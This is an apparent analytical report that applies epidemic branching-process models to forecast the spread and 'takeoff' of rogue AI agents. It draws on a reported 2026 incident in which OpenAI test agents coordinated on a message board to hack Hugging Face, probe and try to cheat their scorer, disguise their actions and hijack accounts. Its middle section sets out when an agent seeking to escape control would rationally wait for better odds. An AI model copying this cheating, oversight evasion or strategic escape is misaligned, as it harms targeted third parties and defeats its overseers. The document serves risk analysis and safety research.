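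An agent lasts 1/μ rounds on average and produces κp(N) new agents per round, so R is κp(N)/μ, or p(N) divided by the break-even rate of 0.20.

| Agents working together | Chance that an attempt succeeds | R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 0.04 |
| 4 | 5.5% | 0.28 |
| 16 | 10% | 0.50 |
| 100 | 16% | 0.78 |
| 463 | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1,200 | 23% | 1.13 |
| 10,000 | 28% | 1.41 |

Ecologists call this pattern a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who found with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone.

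A list of small chains that died out would describe only the top rows of the table. Nearly all chains that start with one agent would end there, and 1 − n/C would correctly give an R well below 0.1 for agents in ones and twos. Collecting more of these chains would narrow the interval around that figure but would not help estimate R for 500 agents. A group could also reach 463 agents without growing from one by itself, because a developer could launch 500 at once or agents already running could find a shared message board.

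The growth equation describes the average population, which can be misleading when a whole group succeeds or fails together. Suppose that a success doubles the group and that 20% of the original agents stop in every round. At the critical size, one attempt in five succeeds, so the group grows by 80% in one round out of five and shrinks by 20% in the others. The average change is zero, but ten rounds with two successes leave only 54% of the group (1.8² × 0.8⁸). On these assumptions, a typical group would need about 7,800 agents before it tended to grow. At smaller sizes, a few lucky groups would account for most of the average growth.

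This is a toy model, and nobody has measured a critical size for real agents. The result is also very sensitive to its inputs. Raising the break-even rate from 20% to 30% raises the critical size from 463 to about 21,000. Crawley and Tanaka fitted β to OpenAI's published results for groups of one, four and 16 agents on a test of exploiting known software flaws, and got values from 0.025 to 0.069. In the worked example, those values would give critical sizes from about 1,800 down to about 90. They warn that each fit uses only three points and that many other curves would fit as well.

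The strongest objection to the model is that agents in large groups interfere with each other's work. Crawley and Tanaka consider several versions of this objection. If a shared channel or evaluator limits the group's useful work, the critical size in one example rises to 550, and no group grows if β is below about 0.026. If crowding eventually reduces the total work done, only groups with between about 760 and 2,610 agents grow.

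The Hugging Face incident offers some evidence for both sides. METR believes the agents on the message board reached milestones that even very long-lived lone agents probably couldn't have, such as building modified versions of the test's target programs and putting them in a shared cache. But they never found a general way to cheat the test, and METR found it hard to tell how much coordination had helped them and how much it had distracted them. The board became so crowded that a list of its top level was 14 megabytes. Agents responded by creating separate mailboxes, so at least some of the congestion was avoidable.

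Larger groups are also easier to notice. Heavy traffic from agents caused the outage of 4 July, which led OpenAI to open a security investigation the next day. The model uses the same share of agents lost per round for every group size. Based on the figures in the table, a group of 1,200 would fall back below the threshold if that share rose by more than 13%.

Measuring success at several group sizes would test the assumption. Crawley and Tanaka propose that developers increase the number of agents gradually in a controlled environment and repeat the measurements for each new model. The published results they found for security tasks cover at most 16 agents, whereas OpenAI has run about 10,000 at once on a mathematical problem. Until such measurements exist, a list of chains should record how many other agents each case could work with, and an R estimated from small groups should not be applied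 to large ones.

### Methods that outlive the agents that found them

A pathogen can cross the threshold by adapting to its new host. *The role of evolution in the emergence of infectious diseases* (Antia, Regoes and colleagues, 2003) models a pathogen whose R in people starts below one. Each new human infection has a small chance of carrying a mutant with an R above one. The original strain always dies out, but its chain of infections may produce the mutant before that happens.

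Each transmission in a chain is a chance to produce a mutant infection, and each introduction leads to an average of R/(1 − R) transmissions. The table shows how often a chain produces at least one mutant infection if the chance per transmission is 1 in 1,000 and transmission is even.

| R of the original strain | Average transmissions per introduction | Chains that produce the mutant |
|---|---|---|
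| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.025% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.10% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.86% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 3.5% |

Raising R from 0.5 to 0.9 therefore makes adaptation almost nine times as likely per introduction, even though the original strain still can't sustain itself. Antia and colleagues found that the chance of an epidemic depends most strongly on the original strain's R and only modestly on the mutant's. If the pathogen needs several mutations and the early ones bring no benefit, the chance is roughly proportional to the mutation rate raised to the power of the number of mutations. Antia and colleagues also warned that monkeypox could become more likely to adapt as immunity from smallpox vaccination faded, even if its R stayed below one.

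Chain sizes sometimes give warning of this. *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* (Arinaminpathy and McLean, 2009) simulates two routes by which a pathogen's R can rise from 0 to 2. On the gradual route, the pathogen passes through a stage with an R of 0.9, which tends to cause large clusters that die out. On the punctuated route, R stays at 0.1 until the last mutation. In one simulation of this route, 6,173 introductions preceded the epidemic, and only 0.16% of outbreaks had more than two cases. The clusters of H5N1 bird flu in Indonesia were compatible with both routes.

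Arinaminpathy and McLean also conclude that after the first 100 cases without sustained spread, further ones add little information about whether a pathogen can adapt. Whether that holds depends on how many introductions are still to come. By their measure, 100 failed introductions put an upper limit of about 0.7% on the chance of emergence per introduction, and 1,000 lower that limit to about 0.07%. For a developer expecting 10,000 introductions, the first limit allows up to 69 takeoffs and the second up to seven.

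Even when the probability that an introduction causes an epidemic is known, the timing is hard to predict. Kubiak, Arinaminpathy and McLean (2010), in *Insights into the Evolution and Emergence of a Novel Infectious Disease*, show that the number of introductions before an epidemic has a standard deviation about as large as its mean. If each introduction has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an epidemic, there is a 10% chance that one starts within the first 105 introductions and a 5% chance that it takes more than 3,000.

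An AI model's weights don't change while it works, so it doesn't mutate in the biological sense. But as Wu and colleagues point out, a forbidden strategy can persist in text and shared files after the decision that introduced it. The closest counterpart to an adapting virus is therefore the methods and notes that agents leave for later agents.

METR traced how one such method developed. The agents wanted to know how the test was scored, but scoring began only after an agent had submitted its answer, and by then the agent could no longer act. Agent 49903 proposed leaving behind a script to send information about the scorer to the message board. The first scripts that worked, on 9 July, showed only that some process had read the answer file. The agents lost interest until a coordinator read the old reports and assigned other agents to continue. On 11 July, with help from about half a dozen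 others, one agent's script captured the beginning of the command that ran the scorer, and later agents used this to target their own scripts more precisely.

This kind of adaptation can be faster than a virus's. Agents choose what to improve, and everyone who reads the board can use an improvement, including agents outside the chain that produced it. Notes can also remain after a chain ends, whereas a virus's mutations disappear when its chain dies out.

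Suppose that R is 0.5, that takeoff requires two improvements, neither useful alone, and that each transmission has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing the next one. A virus has to acquire both in the same chain, which happens in about one introduction in a million. If AI agents can always find the improvements that earlier chains left behind, takeoff takes about 2,000 introductions on average. The record of short, extinct chains would look the same in both cases until the second improvement arrived.

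But agents also inherit mistakes. Within hours of starting the main board, they had worked out how to generate the answers to their tasks. However, they believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that hadn't found its answer in the intended way. The board's founder passed this belief on to a successor, which then directed hundreds of agents to try to get around this check. According to METR, OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had. Methods also stop working when defenders respond, as the stolen credentials did when Hugging Face revoked them.

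Deleting the notes makes later chains start afresh, as a virus does with each new introduction from animals, but it doesn't prevent new introductions. After OpenAI erased the earlier messages on 6 July, agents were communicating again within about 20 hours of the first new runs. An analyst should record what agents could read at each introduction, then estimate R separately for chains that started with inherited notes and chains that didn't.

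Separating environments would also help, but even weak links may matter. In Kubiak and colleagues' model, a village that sends only ten commuters a day to a large city can behave as part of the city for disease emergence. A few shared files might connect two test environments in the same way.

### Many failures with one cause

Copies of one model often receive the same test, so one fault can set off many introductions at once. Arinaminpathy and McLean left out the possibility that several people catch an infection from the same animal source, and found that including it didn't change their conclusions qualitatively. The problem is more serious for AI agents because a single launch can involve thousands of sessions.

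Suppose a developer expects half of its test environments to have an R of 0.5 and the other half to have an R of 1.5, with even transmission, but doesn't know which are which. It then sees ten chains die out. If each chain occurred in a different environment, the chance of all ten dying out was only about 3% under the developer's assumption, so the result is good evidence that fewer environments are dangerous than the developer expected. If all ten occurred in one environment, the chance was 50%, because that environment may have been one of the safe ones. The ten chains are then good evidence about that environment but almost no evidence about the others.

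Statisticians express this loss of information as an effective sample size. For n observations in batches of m,

effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where ρ is the correlation between observations in the same batch. It is zero if they are no more alike than observations from different batches, and one if they always have the same outcome. The table assumes 100 introductions in ten batches of ten, none of which led to a new case. The upper limits are approximate and assume even transmission.

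| Correlation within a batch, ρ | Effective number of introductions | Upper limit on R at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 53 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.30 |

In large batches, even a weak correlation between runs matters. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents that looked for ways to cheat were mostly those with impossible tasks. Suppose that 35% of tasks are impossible, and that agents cheat in 20% of runs on those tasks and never on the rest. The correlation between runs of the same task is then only 0.14. But if a developer runs ten tasks 100 times each, the 1,000 runs give an estimate of the cheating rate only about as precise as 67 independent runs would, because another set of ten tasks might contain twice as many impossible ones, or none.

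This affects the rate of introductions more directly than it affects R. If a hundred agents misbehave because of one fault but then influence others independently, they still provide a hundred observations of transmission. They provide far fewer if they share a channel, a supply of other agents to influence, and a shutdown. The many agents that stopped together on 12 July are closer to one observation of how a case ends than to hundreds.

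Copies of a model don't always act alike, so treating each batch as a single observation would usually be too cautious. In the Hugging Face incident, at least one agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious, while most of the others on the board joined in. A developer can estimate ρ by running each test many times and comparing variation within tests with variation between them. Without that estimate, an analyst should calculate the interval for R twice, first treating each session as one observation and then treating each batch as one.

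Batches also make the effect of group size more dangerous. If collaboration creates a critical group size, one faulty test that sends 500 agents to a shared service could create a group larger than that, even if agents that misbehave alone always fail.

### Agents that wait for a better chance

A virus can't hold back when conditions are poor, so its failed chains show how well it spreads. An AI agent might be able to hold back. Suppose that an agent wants to escape human control, expects people to shut it down if it fails, and can judge its chances. It should act only if

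chance of success × gain > chance of failure × loss

If a model would lose nine times as much from a failed escape as it would gain from a successful one, it should wait until its chance of success is above 90%. There would then be no failed attempts to record, and the first real attempt would probably succeed. Many copies of the model might also reach the same conclusion at about the same time, so the first attempt could involve a large group.

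Some agents in the Hugging Face incident weighed their chances. Agent 49903, which had proposed the scripts for studying the scorer, prepared a more ambitious script that might have interfered with the scoring. It put the risk of failure at more than 10% and perhaps above 20%, decided the likely benefit was smaller than the risk, and deleted the script minutes before submitting its answer. After another agent tried to force its environment to reset and never returned, others on the board warned against repeating the experiment and became more careful.

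Most of the behaviour METR describes was much less patient. Agents often joined the attack without a clear idea of how it would help them, although many recognised that it was outside their task. Some accepted near-certain failure on their own task to get information for the other agents. One announced a risky plan and allowed about 40 seconds for objections before going ahead. The agents also left more than 70,000 messages and files where investigators could later read them.

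This shows that these models don't reliably wait for good odds, but other models might. The agents were trying to pass a test, and an agent with more to lose might behave differently. An incident list also includes only agents that acted, so finding impatient agents on it doesn't rule out patient ones that are still waiting.

Agents may also hold back for ethical reasons. METR describes an agent that considered emailing a researcher to request access to a dataset, and asked the board for permission first. The agents then dropped the idea because of ethical concerns. A list of chains doesn't show whether an agent held back because it thought an action was wrong or because it expected to be caught.

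No statistic calculated from chains can distinguish these explanations. Suppose one model would never try to escape, and another would try only if it had a 90% chance of success, which it hasn't had yet. Both have an empty record, which is equally probable under either explanation and so isn't evidence for one over the other. Adding more chains doesn't help if they all come from agents that act rashly, though the resulting estimate of R may be good for those agents.

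The best reply to this objection is that a model would find it difficult to maintain perfect restraint across a very large number of sessions. If a model were waiting for an opportunity but misjudged its chances in one session out of 10,000, then 100,000 sessions with an apparent opportunity would produce about ten premature attempts. The chance of none would be less than one in 20,000. If investigators found no attempts, the model would have to be extremely consistent, or they would have to have missed its mistakes. But this argument depends on an unknown error rate, and a more capable model might make fewer errors.

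Experiments could provide evidence, which chains can't, about whether a model is holding back for strategic reasons. A developer could put copies of the model in sealed environments that differ only in how likely an escape appears to succeed. If attempts rose sharply as success appeared more likely, that would suggest the model had been holding back strategically. A model that recognised the test could still hold back, so the developer would also need to examine its reasoning. The agents' reasoning in the Hugging Face incident was unusually revealing. They tried to disguise their recorded actions but, as far as METR could tell, not their reasoning, apparently because they didn't expect the scorer to read it.

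## Turn the estimates into a risk forecast and update it

If one introduction dies out with probability q, then n independent introductions all die out with probability qⁿ. The forecast is therefore

chance of at least one takeoff = 1 − qⁿ

Below the threshold, q is one, so the forecast probability of takeoff is zero however many introductions there are. Above it, q is less than one, so qⁿ shrinks towards zero as introductions accumulate, and takeoff becomes almost certain.

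| R | Transmission | Chance of takeoff in 10 introductions | In 100 introductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Even or uneven | 0 | 0 |
| 1.05 | k = 0.1 | 8% | 59% |
| 1.05 | Even | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 1.5 | k = 0.1 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 1.5 | Even | 99.98% | Over 99.9% |

A forecast of zero doesn't mean that nothing bad will happen. With R at 0.95, 100 introductions lead to about 2,000 cases on average.

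Nobody knows R or k for AI agents, so the analyst has to list the plausible combinations, give each a probability, calculate 1 − qⁿ for each, and take the probability-weighted average. The numbers in the following example are hypothetical.

### Ten chains that died out

A developer thinks that R is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, with k at 0.1 either way. It then records ten chains that all die out by themselves. If R is 0.5 this was certain to happen, and if R is 1.5 it had a 50% chance. By Bayes' rule,

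chance that R is 1.5 = (0.5 × 0.50) / (0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 1) = 33%

If R is 1.5, at least one of the next 100 introductions will almost certainly take off. The overall chance that at least one does is therefore also about 33%, provided that conditions stay the same. It was 50% before the ten chains, so the risk has fallen by only a third even though none of them took off.

| Chains that have died out | Chance that R is 1.5 | Chance of takeoff in the next 10 introductions | In the next 100 |
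|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 10 | 33% | 17% | 33% |
| 20 | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| 50 | 3% | 1.5% | 3% |

If transmission were evenly shared, the same ten chains would reduce the chance that R is 1.5 from 50% to about 1 in 6,000, and the forecast would fall with it. A developer who considered even transmission and a k of 0.1 equally likely would put that chance at 20%. Almost all of the 20% would come from the case where transmission is uneven, because ten extinct chains practically rule out an R of 1.5 with even transmission.

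These figures use only the fact that the chains died out. The sizes of the chains add a little more information. With k at 0.1, the chance that R is 1.5 would be 27% instead of 33% if all ten chains were isolated cases.

After the ten chains, the chance that at least one of 100 introductions takes off is 33%. All 100 share the same unknown R, so either none of them can take off or each has about a 7% chance. Averaging the two possible values of R before calculating the forecast gives the wrong answer, because the average is 0.83, which is below the threshold and would make the forecast zero. Averaging q is also wrong, since it gives 0.978 and a forecast of 1 − 0.978¹⁰⁰, or 90%.

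### One large chain that people stopped

Suppose that an eleventh chain reaches 50 cases and the developer shuts down every agent involved. With k at 0.1, a chain reaches at least 50 cases about 0.2% of the time if R is 0.5 and 7.7% if R is 1.5. This outcome is 37 times as likely if R is 1.5, which raises the probability of that value from 33% to 95%. The forecast for the next 100 introductions also rises to 95%.

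How the chain ended matters as much as its size. The table shows four possibilities for the eleventh incident, each starting from 33%.

| Eleventh incident | Probability if R is 0.5 | Probability if R is 1.5 | Chance that R is 1.5 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One case, ends by itself | 84% | 76% | 31% |
| One case, people stop it at once | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| 50 cases, ends by itself | 0.010% | 0.024% | 54% |
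| 50 cases, then people stop it | 0.21% | 7.7% | 95% |

The probabilities in the second and fourth rows are for reaching at least the size listed. The estimate stays at 33% in the second row because an agent that people stop before it can influence anyone provides no evidence about R.

Under even transmission the swing would be larger, from 1 in 6,000 to about 99%. But ten extinct chains followed by one of at least 50 cases would have a probability of only about 1 in 11,000 if R were 1.5 and transmission were even, and far less if R were 0.5. With R at 1.5 and k at 0.1, the probability would be about 4%. A developer who had been unsure about k should therefore conclude that transmission is probably very uneven.

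The 95% also depends on which values of R the developer considered. If the lower value had been 0.9 instead of 0.5, the ten extinct chains would still have given 33%, but the stopped chain would have raised that only to 60%, because a process with an R of 0.9 reaches 50 cases fairly often. A real forecast should use a range of values on both sides of the threshold and allow for the possibility that the large chain is on the list only because it was large.

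### What a contained incident should change

A contained incident should always raise the estimated rate of introductions above what it would have been if nothing had happened. Suppose a developer's starting estimate is equivalent to seeing four introductions in 12 months, or 0.33 a month. One introduction in the next month makes it five in 13 months, or 0.38, whereas a month with none would have lowered it to 0.31. The expected number of future introductions rises further if the developer plans to run more agents.

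The estimate of R can rise or fall, depending on the chain's size and how it ended, as in the table above.

Confidence in the safeguards depends on what ended the incident. Suppose a developer thinks its monitor is equally likely to have a 90% or a 30% chance of catching a growing chain early. If the monitor catches one early, the probability that it has the higher detection rate rises from 50% to 75%. If it misses one, that probability falls to about 13%, even if the chain then ends for some other reason.

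By that standard, OpenAI's monitoring gets no credit for containing the Hugging Face attack, since it was Hugging Face that locked the attackers out. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI learned of the breach a week after it happened, and its monitoring systems failed to alert the researchers running the test.

In an earlier episode at OpenAI, the weakness was in the response rather than the detection. CyberScoop reports that a monitoring tool flagged agents' activity in the shared software service on 27 June, but OpenAI allowed the run to continue and took the service offline only after it failed on 4 July. A developer should therefore record detection and response separately, since a better monitor wouldn't have helped if nobody acted on its warning.

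### When a near miss is reassuring

People tend to find near misses more reassuring than they should. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), students and NASA staff rated a project manager whose mission had succeeded, failed, or avoided failure partly by chance. They rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success.

In another experiment, Dillon and Tinsley asked participants to decide whether to take a risk with a simulated Mars rover. Everyone saw the same data on failures, but one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group felt safer and was more willing to take the risk.

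How people interpret a near miss also affects how they judge risk. Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes later research by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, who found that people underestimated a hazard and took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that didn't happen, and did the opposite when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened.

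Participants in the rover experiment had already seen the failure data, so the rover's past luck was a poor reason to feel safer. For AI agents, however, R is unknown, so a chain that had every opportunity to grow but died out by itself is a good reason to feel slightly safer. It would be a mistake to feel much safer, or to feel any safer after a chain that was growing until somebody stopped it.

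Even a chain that died out by itself can raise the forecast risk if it leads the developer to expect more introductions. Suppose the developer who gave equal odds to an R of 0.5 and 1.5 expects ten introductions next year, which gives a forecast of 25%. One chain then dies out, lowering the chance that R is 1.5 from 50% to 48%. If the developer now expects 11 introductions, the forecast rises to 26%, and if the developer expects 20, it rises to 36%.

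For a developer that already expected 100 introductions, the same incident slightly lowers the forecast, from 50% to 48%. If R is 1.5, at least one of those introductions will almost certainly take off, so expecting a few more hardly changes the risk. The incident is therefore alarming only where incidents had seemed rare.

### The dispute over the 2026 incidents

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, sees the Hugging Face attack as a major warning and perhaps the last clear one. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra calls focusing only on securing test environments a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable in six months and, if they have the same motives, will look hard for any remaining holes.

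In the forecast's terms, Cotra expects introductions to continue despite better sandboxes, and doubts that conditions will stay the same long enough for a forecast from today's R to be useful. The idea that this might be the last clear warning is about ascertainment. The agents were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer, and later ones might try as hard to fool human investigators. The public list of incidents could then get shorter even as introductions increased.

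The opposite view is that the attack was a one-off, caused by an unlucky combination of impossible tasks, a shared service and missing safeguards. This is mainly a claim that n will be small. It doesn't imply that R was low, because hundreds of agents joined the attack after it began.

Later reports make a small n hard to defend. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents were hijacking user accounts on Hugging Face and probing the site as early as May. Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026) describes warnings that OpenAI sent during a broad review of its models' actions. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

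Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, hasn't treated the attack as a one-off either. In an interview cited by the newsletter The Deep View, he said the decision to slow work on the company's most powerful models wasn't the result of just one incident. Those models had shown "various degrees of misalignment".

A more defensible version of the one-off view is that many incidents had a single cause that OpenAI can fix. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, criticises the company for thinking its problem is "mostly prosaic". If OpenAI is right, better security should bring a large and lasting fall in introductions per run, whereas if Cotra is right, the rate should climb again as models improve, unless the models' motives change.

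Incidents that began after the repairs are the best evidence on this question. *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026) describes research suggesting that OpenAI's agents may have attacked a cryptocurrency exchange in September. If so, the July repairs didn't remove every cause, though one uncertain case is weak evidence of the size of any improvement.

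The causes may also include decisions that people will face again. Months before the attack, two OpenAI employees emailed executives to warn them about security, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. The pressure to release quickly returns with every new model, even after a developer has repaired a faulty service.

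Some commentators are reassured that people noticed these failures. *OpenAI needs to hit pause* (Albergotti, 2026) argues that the breaches make it look unlikely that AI will catch humanity wildly off guard. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026), published in July, describes a separate episode in which OpenAI paused access to a long-running model after new kinds of failure, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. Both accounts support the idea that small failures come first and developers can learn from them. This reassurance depends on ascertainment staying high, which Cotra doubts.

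The agents' hacking ability, by contrast, should hardly change a well-informed forecast. Barry (2026) argues in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* that expert assessments and benchmarks had already indicated leading models could carry out this kind of attack. The new information was how many agents would choose to do it and how readily others would join them.

### A forecast from a different model

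EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?* introduces a simulation that uses similar quantities to forecast how much of the work AI does to build new AI systems will be uncooperative. David Johnston, the paper's main author, counts work as uncooperative if it makes later systems harder to oversee and passes on the same tendency. The simulation tracks the split between cooperative and uncooperative work as AI takes over more of the research.

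| Quantity in the simulation | Nearest equivalent in chain analysis | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage: cooperative work that accidentally produces uncooperative AI | Introductions | 6.2% of cooperative work |
| Self-propagation: how well uncooperative work reproduces itself | Transmission before safeguards act | Equal to cooperative work |
| Detection | Ascertainment | Half of all uncooperative work at the start |
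| Repair | Safeguards | Known problems halve in about four months |

Under the central estimates, uncooperative work starts at 5% of the total and settles at about 25%. Because the inputs are very uncertain, EleutherAI also ran the simulation with many sampled values for them. The share stayed below 10%, the level EleutherAI treats as high-risk, in 35% of those runs.

A simplified calculation shows where the 25% comes from. Detection and repair together remove about 28% of uncooperative work at the start, so each unit produces about 0.72 units of successors, a rough counterpart of R. The leakage that escapes repair is 0.062 × 0.72, and dividing this by 1 − 0.72 gives a long-run share of about 16%. This is the same calculation as dividing introductions by 1 − R. The simulated share is higher because uncooperative AI also works on evading detection, which gradually raises the counterpart of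 R to about 0.8.

Several single changes would bring the central result below 10%:

- halving leakage
- making uncooperative work about 30% worse at reproducing itself
- tripling the investment in monitoring
- repairing known problems six times as fast.

Developers can only repair what they have detected, so faster repair cannot bring the uncooperative share below about 8%.

The most questionable assumption is that all the misbehaviour developers observe today reproduces itself. EleutherAI acknowledges that most of it doesn't, but expects this to change. If only a tenth reproduced itself, uncooperative work would settle at about 1.5%. The simulation also holds leakage and self-propagation constant. When EleutherAI let them fluctuate, the share of runs staying below 10% fell from 35% to between 20% and 29%, depending on the size and pattern of the fluctuations.

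The simulation gives the same outcome whenever its inputs are the same, so the 35% reflects only uncertainty about the inputs. The chain forecast includes that kind of uncertainty and also accounts for luck, because a chain can die out by chance.

Under both approaches, a good record is weak evidence of safety. In EleutherAI's sampled runs, the chance of staying below 10% rose from 35% to 60% if observed misbehaviour was no higher than today's level when AI did as much of the research as people, and fell to 29% if it was higher. But every good run had a bad counterpart in which observed misbehaviour stayed within two percentage points of the good run's level throughout. EleutherAI calls for measuring the "reproduction numbers" of uncooperative behaviours through every known channel, which would help with both kinds of forecast.

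### Halving introductions or halving R

A developer can try to prevent agents from starting forbidden activity or prevent it from spreading. The table compares halving introductions with halving R for the developer whose ten chains all died out. That result left a 33% chance that R is 1.5 and a 67% chance that it is 0.5. The last column shows the expected number of cases if R is 0.5.

| Measure | Takeoff risk, next 10 introductions | Takeoff risk, next 100 introductions | Expected cases from 100 introductions if R is 0.5 |
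|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 17% | 33% | 200 |
| Halve introductions | 10% | 32% | 100 |
| Halve R | 0 | 0 | 133 |

If R is 1.5, halving the table's 100 introductions barely changes the forecast, because at least one of the remaining 50 is still almost certain to take off. Halving R instead would lower it to 0.75, below the threshold of 1, and remove the risk of takeoff.

Halving introductions prevents more cases than halving R when R is below two thirds, as it is at 0.5. Above two thirds, halving R prevents more. The benefit of prevention is larger in EleutherAI's simulation than in this arithmetic, because halving leakage there more than halves the long-run share of uncooperative AI. With less uncooperative AI, less work also goes into evading detection.

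Above the threshold, preventing introductions mainly delays takeoff. With R at 1.5 and k at 0.1, takeoff requires about 15 introductions on average. That takes about 15 months at one introduction a month, and about 30 months at half that rate. The delay could be valuable if the developer uses it to reduce R.

Separating agents that don't need to communicate, or training models to refuse other agents' invitations, reduces R. Repairing a sandbox mostly reduces introductions, but it also reduces R if the fault let agents reach one another, as OpenAI's shared service did.

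Halving R isn't always enough to prevent a takeoff. If R were 2.5 and k were 0.1, halving R to 1.25 would still leave a 98% chance of at least one takeoff in 100 introductions. Also halving the introductions to 50 would lower that chance only to about 86%, so the developer would have to reduce R further, to below 1.
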